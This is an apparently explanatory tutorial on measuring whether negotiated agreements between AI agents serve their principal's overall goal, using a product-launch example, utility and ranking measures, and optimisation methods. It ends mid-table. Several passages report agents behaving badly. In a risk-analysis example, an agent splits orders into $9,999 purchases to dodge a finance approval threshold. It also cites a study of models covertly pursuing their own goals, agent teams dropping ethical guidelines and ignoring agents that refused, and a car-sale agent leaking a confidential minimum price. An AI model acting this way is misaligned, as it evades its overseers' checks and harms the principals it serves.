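# How to measure whether an agreement between AI agents serves the principal's overall goal

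## What is being judged, with an example in numbers

An AI agent is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that pursues a goal someone has given it by taking actions such as sending messages, placing orders, editing files or accepting terms. When several agents' tasks depend on each other, the agents have to agree on a plan, often by negotiating in ordinary language. Each agent argues from its own objective, which usually covers only part of the wider aim of the person or organisation behind it. To judge whether an agreement serves that wider aim, an evaluator compares the chosen plan with the other plans available to the agents and with what would have happened without an agreement. Economists and game theorists developed most of the measures for this comparison long before language models existed, and different measures can give different answers about which plan is best.

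Firms already delegate this kind of bargaining. Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 2026). *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) lists similar services for consumers, including Li's employer, Pine AI, which negotiates bills by telephone.

### Principal, plan, utility and no deal

The *principal* is the person or organisation an agent acts for. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a protocol for coordinating agents that belong to different owners, also requires the agent to be accountable to the principal. Li and Shi illustrate the relation with the sale of a used car. The owner asks $15,000, tells her agent that she would accept no less than $12,000, and instructs it to keep that minimum private. A buyer asks for the lowest price, and the agent reveals it. The buyer then makes a take-it-or-leave-it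 offer of $11,500 in cash, and the agent accepts, although this is $500 below the owner's minimum.

The *joint plan*, or agreement, is what the agents agree to do. In the car sale it is a single price. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapts scenarios from business-school negotiation courses, where a plan can be a bundle of terms such as salary, start date and location. Some bundles are better than others for both sides, because the parties care about different terms. With more parties, a plan can become a long list of promises. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds games, some from the documents of a climate-negotiation exercise, in which the parties take turns making binding commitments towards goals that each party values differently.

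*Utility* is a number that measures how good a plan is by one agent's own objective. For an agent told to cut delivery times, a plan with fast deliveries has high utility, whatever the plan costs. The scale is often set by convention, and a utility of 6 for one agent need not mean the same as a 6 for another. Zhu and colleagues also allow a utility of minus infinity for plans that break a condition a party will not compromise on.

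The *no-deal outcome* is whatever happens if the agents fail to agree, and it is seldom worth zero to the principal. The car's owner, for example, keeps her car and may sell it to someone else next week. In the games of Benac and colleagues, parties that do not negotiate still choose their commitments individually, and the benchmark scores a negotiation method by how much it raises the total payoff above what they get that way. An evaluator who sets the no-deal outcome to zero by default may credit the agents with value that the principal would have had anyway.

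*Surplus* is what an agreement adds over the no-deal outcome. A plan is *individually rational* if each agent's own utility is at least as high under the plan as under no deal.

In symbols, number the agents i = 1, …, n. Write X for the set of plans available to them, x for a plan in X, and d for the no-deal outcome. Agent i's utility from x is uᵢ(x), and its surplus is

sᵢ(x) = uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(d).

The plan x is individually rational if sᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every agent i. The agents' no-deal utilities, (u₁(d), …, uₙ(d)), form the *disagreement point*. Zhu and colleagues look for plans that give every party a surplus strictly above zero, because someone who gains nothing may prefer to walk away and avoid the effort and risk. Under either condition, there may be no acceptable plan, and then the right result is no deal.

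The *overall objective* V gives the value V(x) of each plan x to the principal, whose own surplus is V(x) − V(d). These definitions don't require V to be related to the agents' utilities. An agent's utility may rise with V across some plans and fall as V rises across others, and the latter plans make agreements hard to judge.

Language-model agents do not always meet even the modest requirement of individual rationality. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer had information about demand that the seller lacked. The agents agreed in 98.9% of the negotiations. The weakest tier of models accepted a contract that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of cases, the middle tier in 0.6%, and the strongest tier in none. Zhu and colleagues found a milder form of the problem. Nine of their 13 models respected their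 walk-away value in at least 99% of cases, and the worst, ERNIE-4.5, did so in 95.0%.

So checking each agreement against the no-deal outcome matters a lot for weak models and little for strong ones, at least in settings like Liang and Xu's, where the agent's utility is its principal's profit. Where utility and V differ, an individually rational plan can still harm the principal, and better bargaining by the agents does not prevent this. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, use the economists' term *agency loss* for the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system does. They trace the loss to two conditions. The agents' goals diverge from the principal's, and the agents hold information that the principal cannot easily observe, since each model works from its own documents and may not reveal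 its reasoning. Their main case is a model that covertly pursues a goal of its own, but goals can also diverge innocently because somebody wrote each agent's instructions with one department in mind.

### One principal or several

Agents that negotiate with each other may work for the same principal or for different ones. "The overall goal" has a clear owner only if they share a principal.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers agents inside a single organisation that controls how each is set up. In one invented example, a retailer has an inventory agent, whose target is to have goods in stock when customers order, and a cash-flow agent, whose target is to keep little money tied up in unsold goods. The inventory agent orders three months of buffer stock. The cash-flow agent delays the orders and later requires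 the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000, so the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The retailer loses its bulk discounts and has too little of some goods and too much of others, although both agents technically meet their targets. We can call this result bad without further argument, because the retailer set both targets to increase its profits and could overrule either agent. Reid and colleagues also warn of a less obvious failure, in which agents for different business units reach a compromise that is worse for all of them than it needs to be.

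An agreement can fail the principal even when the agents' targets are not opposed. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams whose members had different roles and a common goal, on 12 consultancy and software tasks. On average, the teams did better on the business goal and worse on the ethical guidelines that the developer publishes for its models. In the transcripts, agents worked on narrow sub-problems and dropped constraints that applied to the whole task. When some agents in a consultancy refused to contribute to a proposal, the others stopped e-mailing them and carried on. A client who cares about the guidelines as well as the profits then receives a plan that all the remaining agents support but that leaves out part of V.

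With several principals, an evaluator must first decide whose value to measure. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees, without human intervention during the bargaining, and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market with different models. The same broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when the larger model, Opus 4.5, did the selling, and for $38 when the smaller Haiku 4.5 did. The seller will prefer the first price and the buyer the second, and there is no principal above them both whose goal could determine which agreement is better.

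Qian and colleagues distinguish cases by who has the authority to settle a dispute. If all the agents answer to one principal, that principal can decide it. Independent principals have to agree among themselves, or fix a rule or an arbiter in advance. An evaluator also has to choose a standard when the principals are independent. The evaluator can take one side, let V be that principal's profit, and treat the other agent as a limit on how much profit is attainable. Alternatively, the evaluator can judge the parties together, for example by their total surplus, but must then justify that standard because no principal has set it.

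Measuring the joint surplus and measuring one side's share of it can lead to very different conclusions about the same negotiations. Liang and Xu's agents captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint surplus, leaving aside the cost of delay. But when models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer's share of the surplus averaged 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The buyer's share matters most to a purchasing manager's firm, and the joint figure doesn't show it.

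Whether a case has one principal or several can depend on who is asking. Qian and colleagues open with two engineers on one software team, Alice and Bob, whose coding agents both set out to change the same login code. Alice's agent is meant to repair a security fault, and Bob's to remove duplication. Qian and colleagues treat Alice and Bob as two principals because neither has authority over the other's agent. Their employer, though, presumably has authority over both. If the employer wants to know whether the merged code is good, there is one principal, and V is the value of the code to the employer.

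### A product launch

An invented example with one principal shows how the yardsticks differ. A company is about to launch a software product. Its sales and engineering departments each have an agent, and the two agents negotiate the launch date, the features and the checks before release. The sales agent's objective is orders signed this quarter. The engineering agent's objective is to complete its projects with little overtime and few emergency repairs. V is the value of the outcome to the company, in thousands of dollars, including costs that appear in neither agent's objective.

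| Outcome | Sales agent's utility | Engineering agent's utility | Value to the company, V ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Sales plan | 9 | 2 | 60 |
| Even plan | 5 | 5 | 70 |
| Tested plan | 4 | 4 | 100 |
| Thin plan | 3 | 3 | 30 |

Without a deal, the company keeps last quarter's schedule and goes on selling what it has, which is worth $40,000. Both agents have a utility of 0 in that case, so each agent's surplus from a deal equals its utility. The company's surplus is the value of the deal minus $40,000, so the Sales plan, which is worth $60,000, gives it a surplus of only $20,000.

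The Sales plan has an early date and the long list of features customers asked for. Engineering gets some extra staff in return and gains slightly, but the rush leaves faults that the company pays for later. The Even plan moves the date back and shortens the list until each agent gains 5. The Tested plan is the Even plan with a security test before release. The test takes time from both departments, so sales signs fewer orders within the quarter, engineering works longer hours, and each agent's utility drops from 5 to 4. The company is $30,000 better off with the test, because repairing a flaw before release costs far less than dealing with a break-in afterwards.

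Under the Thin plan, the company ships a half-finished product. Sales has something new to offer and engineering can close the project, so each gets a utility of 3. Refunds and repairs then use up the proceeds, and the company ends with $30,000, which is $10,000 less than if the agents had reached no agreement. The Thin plan is still individually rational, like the three others in the table.

Both agents do better without the security test, so they don't disagree about it. Conflict between agents is separate from conflict with the principal, and experimenters often control only the first. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of paired agents with projects of their own, uses a compatibility ratio, which is the highest joint reward available divided by the sum of what each agent could get if it had its own way. At a ratio of 1, both agents can have their best result at once.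 The study generates scenarios at 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The launch has a ratio of (9 + 2)/(9 + 5), or about 0.79. If the Sales plan is removed from the table, the Even plan becomes the best plan for both agents and the ratio rises to 10/10 = 1. The agents then have no conflict with each other, but they still leave out the test and the company still forgoes $30,000.

Which plan in the full table comes out best depends on the measure. The Sales plan has the highest sum of the agents' utilities. The Even plan is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the agents' gains over no deal. The Tested plan has the highest value for the company. Counting deals doesn't distinguish between the four plans, because signing any of them, including the Thin plan, counts as one success.

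The Tested plan is right for this company because the company is the principal and V is its own. Suppose instead that the sales agent worked for a reseller, the engineering agent worked for an independent software house, and the two utilities were these firms' profits. The $100,000 in the last column would then belong to neither firm, and the security test would be a cost to both. The reseller's customers might still want the test, but a deal without it would not count as worse for either firm until the customers got the test into the firms' objectives, by contract or by law.

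## Writing down the principal's goal

The launch table lists V for each plan. In a real case, someone has to work out V, and should do so before reading the agreements. An evaluator who already knows that the agents chose the Even plan can easily find weights that make it look best. People in the company may also disagree about what it wants, and it is better to find that out before scoring anything.

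### What V has to contain

A specification of V starts with the things the principal values and the rates at which it would trade one for another. If the contributions simply add up, V has the form

V(x) = w₁a₁(x) + … + wₘaₘ(x),

where aₖ(x) is the amount of the kth thing under plan x, such as orders, overtime hours or break-ins, and wₖ is its worth per unit, negative for costs. A few extra numbers show how this works in the launch. Suppose the Even plan earns the company $110,000 if nothing goes wrong, an untested release has a 20% chance of a break-in that costs $200,000, and the security test costs $10,000 and removes that risk. In thousands of dollars, the Even plan is then worth 110 − 0.2 × 200 = 70 and the Tested plan 110 − 10 = 100, as in the table.

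Some conditions are hard constraints, which no gain elsewhere can offset. The evaluator must decide how to score an agreement that breaks one, and this choice can reverse a comparison between models. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents agree on a menu when each knew only some of the facts about ingredients and guests' tastes. A menu that needed missing ingredients scored zero, and any other menu scored a percentage of the best attainable value. When tastes were described in ordinary language, GLM-4.7 averaged 65 and GPT-5.1 averaged 56, a gap that could be chance on 60 tasks. But 95% of GLM-4.7's menus were feasible, compared with 60% of GPT-5.1's. Dividing each average by the feasible share gives the mean score for feasible menus alone, which is about 68 for GLM-4.7 and 93 for GPT-5.1. A host who can check a menu against the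 available ingredients and ask for another should prefer GPT-5.1, while one who has to cook whatever the agents decide may be better off with GLM-4.7.

V also needs a horizon, the period over which the principal counts costs and benefits. If the company counted only this quarter, and any break-in came later, the Even plan would be worth $110,000 and the Tested plan $100,000, so the agents would be right to drop the test.

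Time spent negotiating can matter too. Liang and Xu's agents captured 95.4% of the best joint surplus, but this fell to 66.2% when each further round multiplied a party's profit by a discount factor between 0.4 and 0.9. Discounting also changed the ranking of the models. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-Max both reached 98.7% without it. With it, Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 79.3% and Qwen3-Max 50.8%, because Qwen3-Max took 3.75 rounds on average and Gemini-2.5-Flash 2.45. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test, since a round between models lasts only seconds, but it is more realistic for a firm whose staff must review every offer.

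Attitude to risk matters because the Even plan's $70,000 is an average over an 80% chance of gaining $110,000 and a 20% chance of losing $90,000. A large company with many products can reasonably use the average. A small company that might not survive the loss should value the Even plan at less than $70,000, or set a hard limit on the probability of ruin.

Finally, V has to cover the cases in which the agents sign nothing. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a set of bargaining tests for language models, disagreement has a utility of zero, so an agent's expected utility is the probability of a deal times the average utility of its deals. When no deal has a value of its own, the principal's expected value has a second term:

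E[V] = P(deal) × E[V | deal] + P(no deal) × V(d).

V(d) depends on what the organisation does with a deadlock. In the launch, a deadlock leaves the old schedule in place, so V(d) is $40,000. If deadlocks instead went to a manager, who would spend $5,000 worth of time and choose the Tested plan, V(d) would be $95,000. Signing the Even plan would then leave the company $25,000 worse off than a deadlock, even though the plan is worth $30,000 more than the old schedule.

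### How the agents' objectives part from V

An agent's objective can include the right things but give them the wrong weights. The sales agent's objective is signed orders, which the company values mainly as a means to profit. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a small error of this kind does great damage. An agent earns a large reward for reaching its final goal but must then spend a very long time elsewhere, so its average reward is low. If the designer also attaches a small reward to an intermediate goal, an agent that maximises average reward stays there and never reaches the final goal.

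Weights are often wrong because some things are easier to measure than others. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) studies managers' incentives and explains that the best contracts put more weight on the well-measured side of a job, which leads managers to devote too many resources to it. Strengthening incentives on the badly measured side encourages them to game the measure. The study proposes appointing a manager who cares more about the badly measured side than the principal does. By the same reasoning, the agreement might serve V better if the company gave its engineering agent an objective that weights security more heavily than V does.

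Liang and Xu examine another deliberate mismatch. A firm's real cost of delay is fixed, but the firm can instruct its agent to bargain as if it were more or less patient. In their experiment, stated patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the parties split the surplus, and the best setting differed by role and model. An evaluator should therefore score the agreement using the firm's real cost of delay, not the patience specified in the prompt.

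Changing weights does not help when a harm or benefit appears in no agent's objective. A break-in doesn't count in the sales agent's objective or the engineering agent's, and the test takes time from both. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a principal who values several attributes of the world and an agent whose reward covers only some of them. It derives the conditions under which optimising such a reward endlessly drives the principal's overall utility arbitrarily low. This can happen because resources are limited, so the agent can keep raising the attributes in its reward by taking resources from the others. More capable agents could make the launch worse in the same way, by finding more checks to cut. In this model, the principal does better if the reward can refer to every attribute or if the principal can revise it over time.

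When agents compete for a shared resource, each may also value its own share correctly but ignore how its use harms the others. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives the example of two self-driving cars that choose between a motorway and a coast road. A car gets a payoff of 6 if it has the motorway to itself and 2 if it has the coast road to itself. If both take the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does (3 against 2 if the other car is there, 6 against 0 if it isn't). Both cars therefore take it, for a total of 6, while separate roads would give a total of 8. If one taxi firm owned both cars and wanted the highest total, it would get 2 less than it could have, even though each car's objective describes its own journey correctly.

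*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses a market to put language-model agents in a similar position. The agents bid for shares of one divisible resource, and the unit price is the total of their bids divided by the resource's capacity. A higher bid raises the price for everyone, but the bidder's own utility doesn't include the others' losses.

Giving every agent V itself can make it hard for each agent to learn which of its actions help. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, an early work on systems of learning agents, describes two properties that designers want an agent's private utility to have. It should be *factored*, meaning that a change that raises it also raises the global utility, and *learnable*, meaning that it responds mainly to the agent's own actions. In general, designers cannot have both in full. For example, an engineering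 agent that learned from the whole company's profit would have trouble telling how much of a good quarter was due to its own decisions.

### Counting the pairs that an agent ranks as V does

A simple check of misalignment is to take every pair of outcomes and count the pairs in which the agent's utility and V are higher for the same outcome. The launch has five outcomes, counting no deal, and so ten pairs. Both agents rank five of the pairs as V does. The other five are these:

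| Pair | Higher V | Higher utility for the sales agent | Higher utility for the engineering agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal or Thin plan | No deal | Thin plan | Thin plan |
| Sales plan or Even plan | Even plan | Sales plan | Even plan |
| Sales plan or Tested plan | Tested plan | Sales plan | Tested plan |
| Sales plan or Thin plan | Sales plan | Sales plan | Thin plan |
| Even plan or Tested plan | Tested plan | Even plan | Even plan |

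The sales agent agrees with V on 6 of the 10 pairs and the engineering agent on 7. When only one agent disagrees with V, the other has a reason to argue for the plan that is better for the company. Neither agent has such a reason when choosing between no deal and the Thin plan, or between the Even plan and the Tested plan.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the same count into a coefficient that runs from −1, for opposite rankings, to 1, for identical ones. They use it to check whether the reward function of a learning agent matches a person's preferences. With P pairs ranked alike and Q ranked oppositely, it is

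σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

where X₀ counts the pairs tied only under the reward function and Y₀ those tied only for the person. The launch has no ties, so the sales agent scores (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2 and the engineering agent 0.4. The coefficient needs only a ranking from the person, who can leave some pairs out, and it stays the same if someone doubles all of an agent's utilities or adds a constant to them.

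The count ignores the size of each error. It gives the sales agent's misranking of the Tested plan and the Sales plan, an error worth $40,000 to the company, the same weight as its misranking of no deal and the Thin plan, which is worth $10,000. The count also depends on which plans are listed. Adding a few terrible plans that everyone ranks last would raise both agents' shares without changing the negotiation. Real negotiations can have thousands of possible plans, so an evaluator has to sample pairs, and a small sample may mislead. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used the coefficient to screen reward functions for a racing game and found that it needed about 100 comparisons to predict later preferences comfortably better than guessing.

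Correlation is an alternative that accounts for the sizes of the differences. *ALIGN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for choosing among several models' answers, assumes that no agent's utility correlates negatively with the principal's. Across the five launch outcomes, the correlation with V is 0.33 for the sales agent and 0.57 for the engineering agent. Both agents satisfy the assumption, but both still favour leaving out the test.

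### Two agents that take turns on one shared state

These checks compare objectives before the agents do anything. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*, worked out what happens when two agents take turns changing the same thing, much as two departments might keep revising one draft. The shared state is a list of numbers, or vector. Agent W's optimum is the vector w\* and agent U's is u\*. On each turn, an agent takes a step towards its own optimum:

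wₜ₊₁ = uₜ − ηS_W(uₜ − w\*)

uₜ₊₁ = wₜ₊₁ − ηS_U(wₜ₊₁ − u\*)

Here uₜ is the state after U's turn, wₜ₊₁ is the state after W's next turn and η is the step size. The matrices S_W and S_U come from the examples in the agents' prompts and determine how strongly each agent pulls the state in each direction. The agents are small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, trained to take these steps on linear-regression problems.

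For small steps, the state settles where the two agents' pulls cancel. Unless their optima coincide, neither agent generally reaches its own. Along a single direction in which W pulls with strength a and U with strength b, the state settles b/(a + b) of the way from W's optimum to U's. If the strengths are equal, it settles halfway. If W pulls three times as hard as U, it settles a quarter of the way from W's optimum to U's.

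The shortfall grows with the angle θ between the two optima. If both vectors have length L and the agents pull equally hard in all directions, each agent ends L sin(θ/2) from its own optimum, which is about 0.05L at 6°, 0.71L at 90° and almost L at 174°. Cosentino and colleagues ran their trained networks at roughly these three angles, and neither agent reached its optimum at any of them. For unequal pulls, they prove upper and lower bounds on the shortfall relative to the vectors' lengths, and neither bound falls as the angle widens. The final errors also rose with the angle in 1,000 simulated interactions.

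The point where the pulls cancel falls short of both agents' optima, but it also minimises the sum of their losses, so the compromise is exactly right if the principal wants to minimise that sum. Two agents with the same optimum reach it, but that optimum may still leave out the security test. Cosentino and colleagues recommend writing a shared global objective into the agents' prompts. This closes the gap between the agents, but it helps the principal only if the shared objective is close to V. They tested their theory only on linear regression, with the small networks and with GPT-5-mini, so the formulas should not be used to predict the shortfall in a negotiated contract.

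### Where the numbers for V come from

In most experiments the researchers assign V themselves. Wang and colleagues set the value of each dish and task, and Liang and Xu compute profit from a price, a cost and a distribution of demand. Anyone can then recompute any plan's score exactly. The error comes from how much the assigned V differs from a real principal's goal. Liang and Xu, for instance, set the profit from no deal to zero for both sides, but a real buyer usually has another supplier. An experimenter can test how much this matters by running the same negotiations with other no-deal values.

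Companies more often rely on their accounts. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by their distortion and risk. A distorted measure rewards some actions too much and others too little. This quarter's accounts are distorted because they include the cost of the security test but leave out the break-in it may prevent next year. A risky measure also changes for reasons outside the agent's control. Accounts that covered the product's whole life would still show the Even plan $10,000 ahead of the Tested plan in the 80% of cases without a break-in, and $190,000 behind in the rest. A company that judged a single agreement by its outcome would therefore probably reach the wrong conclusion. It should use expected costs, or average the results of many agreements.

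The third source is interviews with the principals. Before its marketplace experiment, Anthropic had Claude interview each participant about the items, the asking prices and the agent's negotiating style. Short interviews miss a lot. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents that had chatted with their participants for five minutes matched the participants' rankings of ten books on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

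Setting explicit weights is harder still. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 2026) asked 11 specialists to set eight weights for a simulated moon lander so that the weights matched an expert's choices between video clips. Specialists who saw only each clip's score adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and landers trained on their final weights touched down on the pad in 20% of attempts. Those who also saw the ranking coefficient made 44 adjustments on average, and their landers touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts. The groups had only five and six members, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Even so, the number of adjustments in both groups is a good reason to ask people for comparisons instead and fit the weights to their answers. People also make mistakes in comparisons, especially between similar options, and an evaluator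 can estimate how often by repeating some questions.

Whatever the source of V, the evaluator should check whether the verdict stays the same under other versions of V that the principal could reasonably hold. In the launch, the least certain number is the probability p of a break-in. In thousands of dollars, the Even plan is worth 110 − 200p and the Tested plan 100, so they are equal at p = 5%. If the company's security staff put p between 10% and 30%, the Tested plan is better by $10,000 to $50,000. If they can say only that p is between 2% and 20%, the evaluator should report that the Even plan is better below 5% and the Tested plan above it, and leave the verdict open. The evaluator should fix these ranges before looking at the agreements, for the same reason that V should be fixed first.

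### When the agents serve different principals

When there are several principals, an evaluator can measure an agreement by its value to just one of them. This suits a firm that is deciding which agent to hire. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a person who lets an agent use their bank account but would not want it to give their money to charity indiscriminately, however good its intentions, or to accept a poor bargain because the other side asked nicely. Li and Shi likewise argue that helping whoever the agent is talking to is the wrong objective when that party is the counterparty. However, an agreement can score well on this measure merely by taking value from the other side.

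A regulator or marketplace operator has more reason to use a stated social objective. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) divides the sum of all the agents' valuations by the highest sum attainable. This score rewards agents for creating value, regardless of how they divide it. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports weighted sums under certain conditions, but someone still has to put the parties' utilities on a common scale.

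Sourbut and colleagues show how the scale can matter even when every agent ranks outcomes as its principal does. If the agents also cooperate perfectly, no principal can do better without another doing worse, but the principals' total may still fall short of the maximum. In the version of the launch with two separate firms, if the table's utilities are the firms' profits, the Sales plan has the higher total, 9 + 2 = 11 against 5 + 5 = 10 for the Even plan. If the software house's agent counts its firm's profits double, the agents' totals become 9 + 4 = 13 for the Sales plan and 5 + 10 = 15 for the Even plan, so agents that maximise their combined total choose the Even plan.

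Reporting each principal's result separately avoids the need for a common scale and shows losses that a joint score hides. Qwen3-Max captured nearly all the joint surplus when it bargained with itself, but as a seller facing other companies' leading models it kept only 27% of the surplus. However, separate reports often give no overall winner. The reseller gains 9 from the Sales plan and 5 from the Even plan, while the software house gains 2 from the Sales plan and 5 from the Even plan. An evaluator who publishes results for readers on both sides should give each firm's gains first, then add a social score with its weights stated, so that readers who would weight the firms differently can recalculate it.

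## Computing the best plan centrally and scoring the distance from it

Once V is written down, an evaluator can work out how much better the agents could have done by comparing their plan with the *central optimum*, the available plan with the highest V. A single solver searches for this optimum using all the relevant information and without needing any agent's consent. V\* denotes the optimum's value.

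### Finding the best plan

The simplest method is to list every plan and compute V for each. In the launch this takes five calculations, and the Tested plan has the highest V, at $100,000. The list should include making no deal, which is sometimes the best choice. *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method for a game in which a coordinator gives each of three players one of five contribution levels. A computer can check all 5³ = 125 joint plans.

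Each additional decision multiplies the number of possible plans. In the task-allocation problems of Wang and colleagues, each of ten tasks goes to one of three agents or to nobody, which gives 4¹⁰ (about a million) allocations, few enough for a laptop to list. The larger generated games of Benac and colleagues have ten players with five possible commitments each, which gives 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) joint plans, so the solver needs a method that skips most of them.

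One such method applies when each of n agents must take exactly one of n tasks. Ten agents can divide ten tasks in 3.6 million ways, but the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the division that minimizes a total, such as distance travelled, without listing them all. The running time of current versions grows only as n³. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. Robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H. Robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Each robot needs its own goal.

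The algorithm subtracts the smallest number in each row from that row, so (3, 5) becomes (0, 2) and (4, 8) becomes (0, 4). It then does the same for each column, which leaves (0, 0) and (0, 2). Next it selects a set of zeros with one in each row and one in each column. Here that set assigns robot 1 to H and robot 2 to G, for a total of 5 + 4 = 9 steps. Every possible assignment uses one number from each row and each column, so the subtractions lowered every assignment's total by the same 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. No number left in the table is negative, so no assignment can take fewer than 9 steps. In larger tables, there may be no such set of zeros after these subtractions. The algorithm then covers all the zeros with as few lines through rows and columns as possible, subtracts the smallest uncovered number from every uncovered number, adds it to the numbers where two lines cross, and checks again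 for a set of zeros.

The Hungarian algorithm minimises a total, which may not be what the principal wants. Suppose robot 1 were 1 step from G and 5 from H, and robot 2 were 5 steps from G and 8 from H. Sending robot 1 to G and robot 2 to H takes 9 steps in total, and the last robot arrives after 8. The reverse takes 10 steps in total, but both robots arrive after 5. A principal who is waiting for both robots should choose the second plan, so the solver has to minimise the longest journey instead of the sum.

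Most joint plans are not one-to-one assignments. *Mixed-integer programming* covers a much wider class, in which V and the constraints are linear and some of the variables must be whole numbers. Benac and colleagues use it to find the best outcome for a whole group of negotiators, ignoring the order of turns. In their formulation, Pᵢₐ is 1 if player i makes commitment a and 0 if not, Sⱼ is the degree to which the group meets goal j, from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is player i's payoff. If goal j is worth Gⱼᵢ to player i, then

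yᵢ = Σⱼ Gⱼᵢ Sⱼ.

Their games have two kinds of goal, and the rules for both translate into linear constraints. A linear goal that requires kⱼ commitments is met in proportion to the number made:

Sⱼ = (1/kⱼ) Σ Pᵢₐ, summed over the required commitments.

An all-or-nothing goal counts only when every required commitment is in place:

Sⱼ ≤ Pᵢₐ for each required commitment, and Sⱼ ≥ Σ Pᵢₐ − (kⱼ − 1).

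The first inequality sets Sⱼ to 0 if a commitment is missing, and the second sets it to 1 if none is missing. Some goals are harmful, and without the second inequality the solver could make all the commitments that bring about a harmful goal and still count the goal as unmet.

Benac and colleagues maximise either the sum or the product of the payoffs yᵢ. If a single principal values goal j at vⱼ, the solver instead maximises V = Σⱼ vⱼSⱼ under the same constraints.

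Some of the games contain a deliberate trap, as in this small example. A joint goal is worth 30 to each of two players and needs one commitment from each. A further commitment by player 2 raises player 1's payoff by 10 and lowers player 2's payoff by 25. If the principal values the total payoff, V = 60S₁ − 15S₂, and the solver makes the two joint commitments, leaves out the third, and reaches V\* = 60. If player 1 instead offers all three as a package, a short-sighted player 2 accepts because it still gains 30 − 25 = 5, and V drops to 45.

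Benac and colleagues also have a different exact solver, which works backwards through small games to find each player's payoff when everyone plays in their own interest. They report a method's error as the sum of the absolute differences between its payoffs and these. This error does not measure distance from the central optimum. If self-interested play gives two players 5 each and a method gives them 7 each, the error is 4 even though both players are better off.

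### When the solver cannot finish

When a large program takes too long to solve, the evaluator can still put V\* between two limits. The value of any known plan is a lower limit, because the best plan is at least as good. To get an upper limit, the evaluator drops some constraints and solves the resulting *relaxed* problem. Every real plan is still allowed in this problem, so the relaxed optimum is at least V\*.

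Suppose a team has ten days for new features. Feature A takes six days and is worth $60,000. Features B and C take five days each and are worth $45,000 each. If the solver can build fractions of features, it builds all of A and four-fifths of B, worth $60,000 + $36,000 = $96,000. The team could build A alone for $60,000 of value, so V\* lies between $60,000 and $96,000. Most solvers then use *branch and bound*. They split the problem into cases with and without B, solve each case with fractions allowed, split again, and discard any branch whose upper limit is below the value of the best plan found so far. Here the search soon finds B and C together, worth $90,000, and rules out every other plan.

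If the solver stops early, having found a plan worth V_L and an upper limit of V_U, the evaluator can report the score as a range. Suppose the agents agreed to build A alone, which is worth 60, and failing to agree would have been worth 0. If V_L is 60 and V_U is 96, the agents achieved between 60/96 = 63% and 60/60 = 100% of what was possible. Once the solver finds the plan worth 90, the range shrinks to 63–67%. If the agents' own plan is worth more than V_L, its value should replace V_L.

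In the multi-party games, one could set a crude upper limit by adding up the value of every goal the principal wants and assuming that no unwanted goal comes about. The best plan can't score above this limit, but the limit is a bad basis for deciding which deals to accept. Benac and colleagues had players judge deals on a similar assumption, that each would eventually get everything it wanted. Players who expect to get every benefit anyway see no reason to sign anything. In large adversarial games with mostly beneficial goals, half of them all-or-nothing, the players ended with a total payoff 567 below what they would have had without negotiating.

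In open-ended conversation there may be no useful upper limit. Shi and colleagues tested agents in role-played dialogues scored by a language-model judge. For one reference score, they told the agent its partner's hidden character, ran each dialogue five times, and kept the run with the highest score. The kept runs averaged 3.54, while the ordinary methods averaged between 2.99 and 3.11. The 3.54 is the best known result, not an upper limit. Part of the lead comes from luck, because the highest of five noisy scores tends to be one the judge set too high.

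### Difference, ratio and normalised score

There are three common ways to compare an agreement x with the optimum:

difference = V\* − V(x)

ratio = V(x) / V\*

normalised score = (V(x) − V(d)) / (V\* − V(d))

For the launch, they give these results:

| Outcome | V ($ thousand) | Difference ($ thousand) | Ratio | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 40 | 60 | 40% | 0% |
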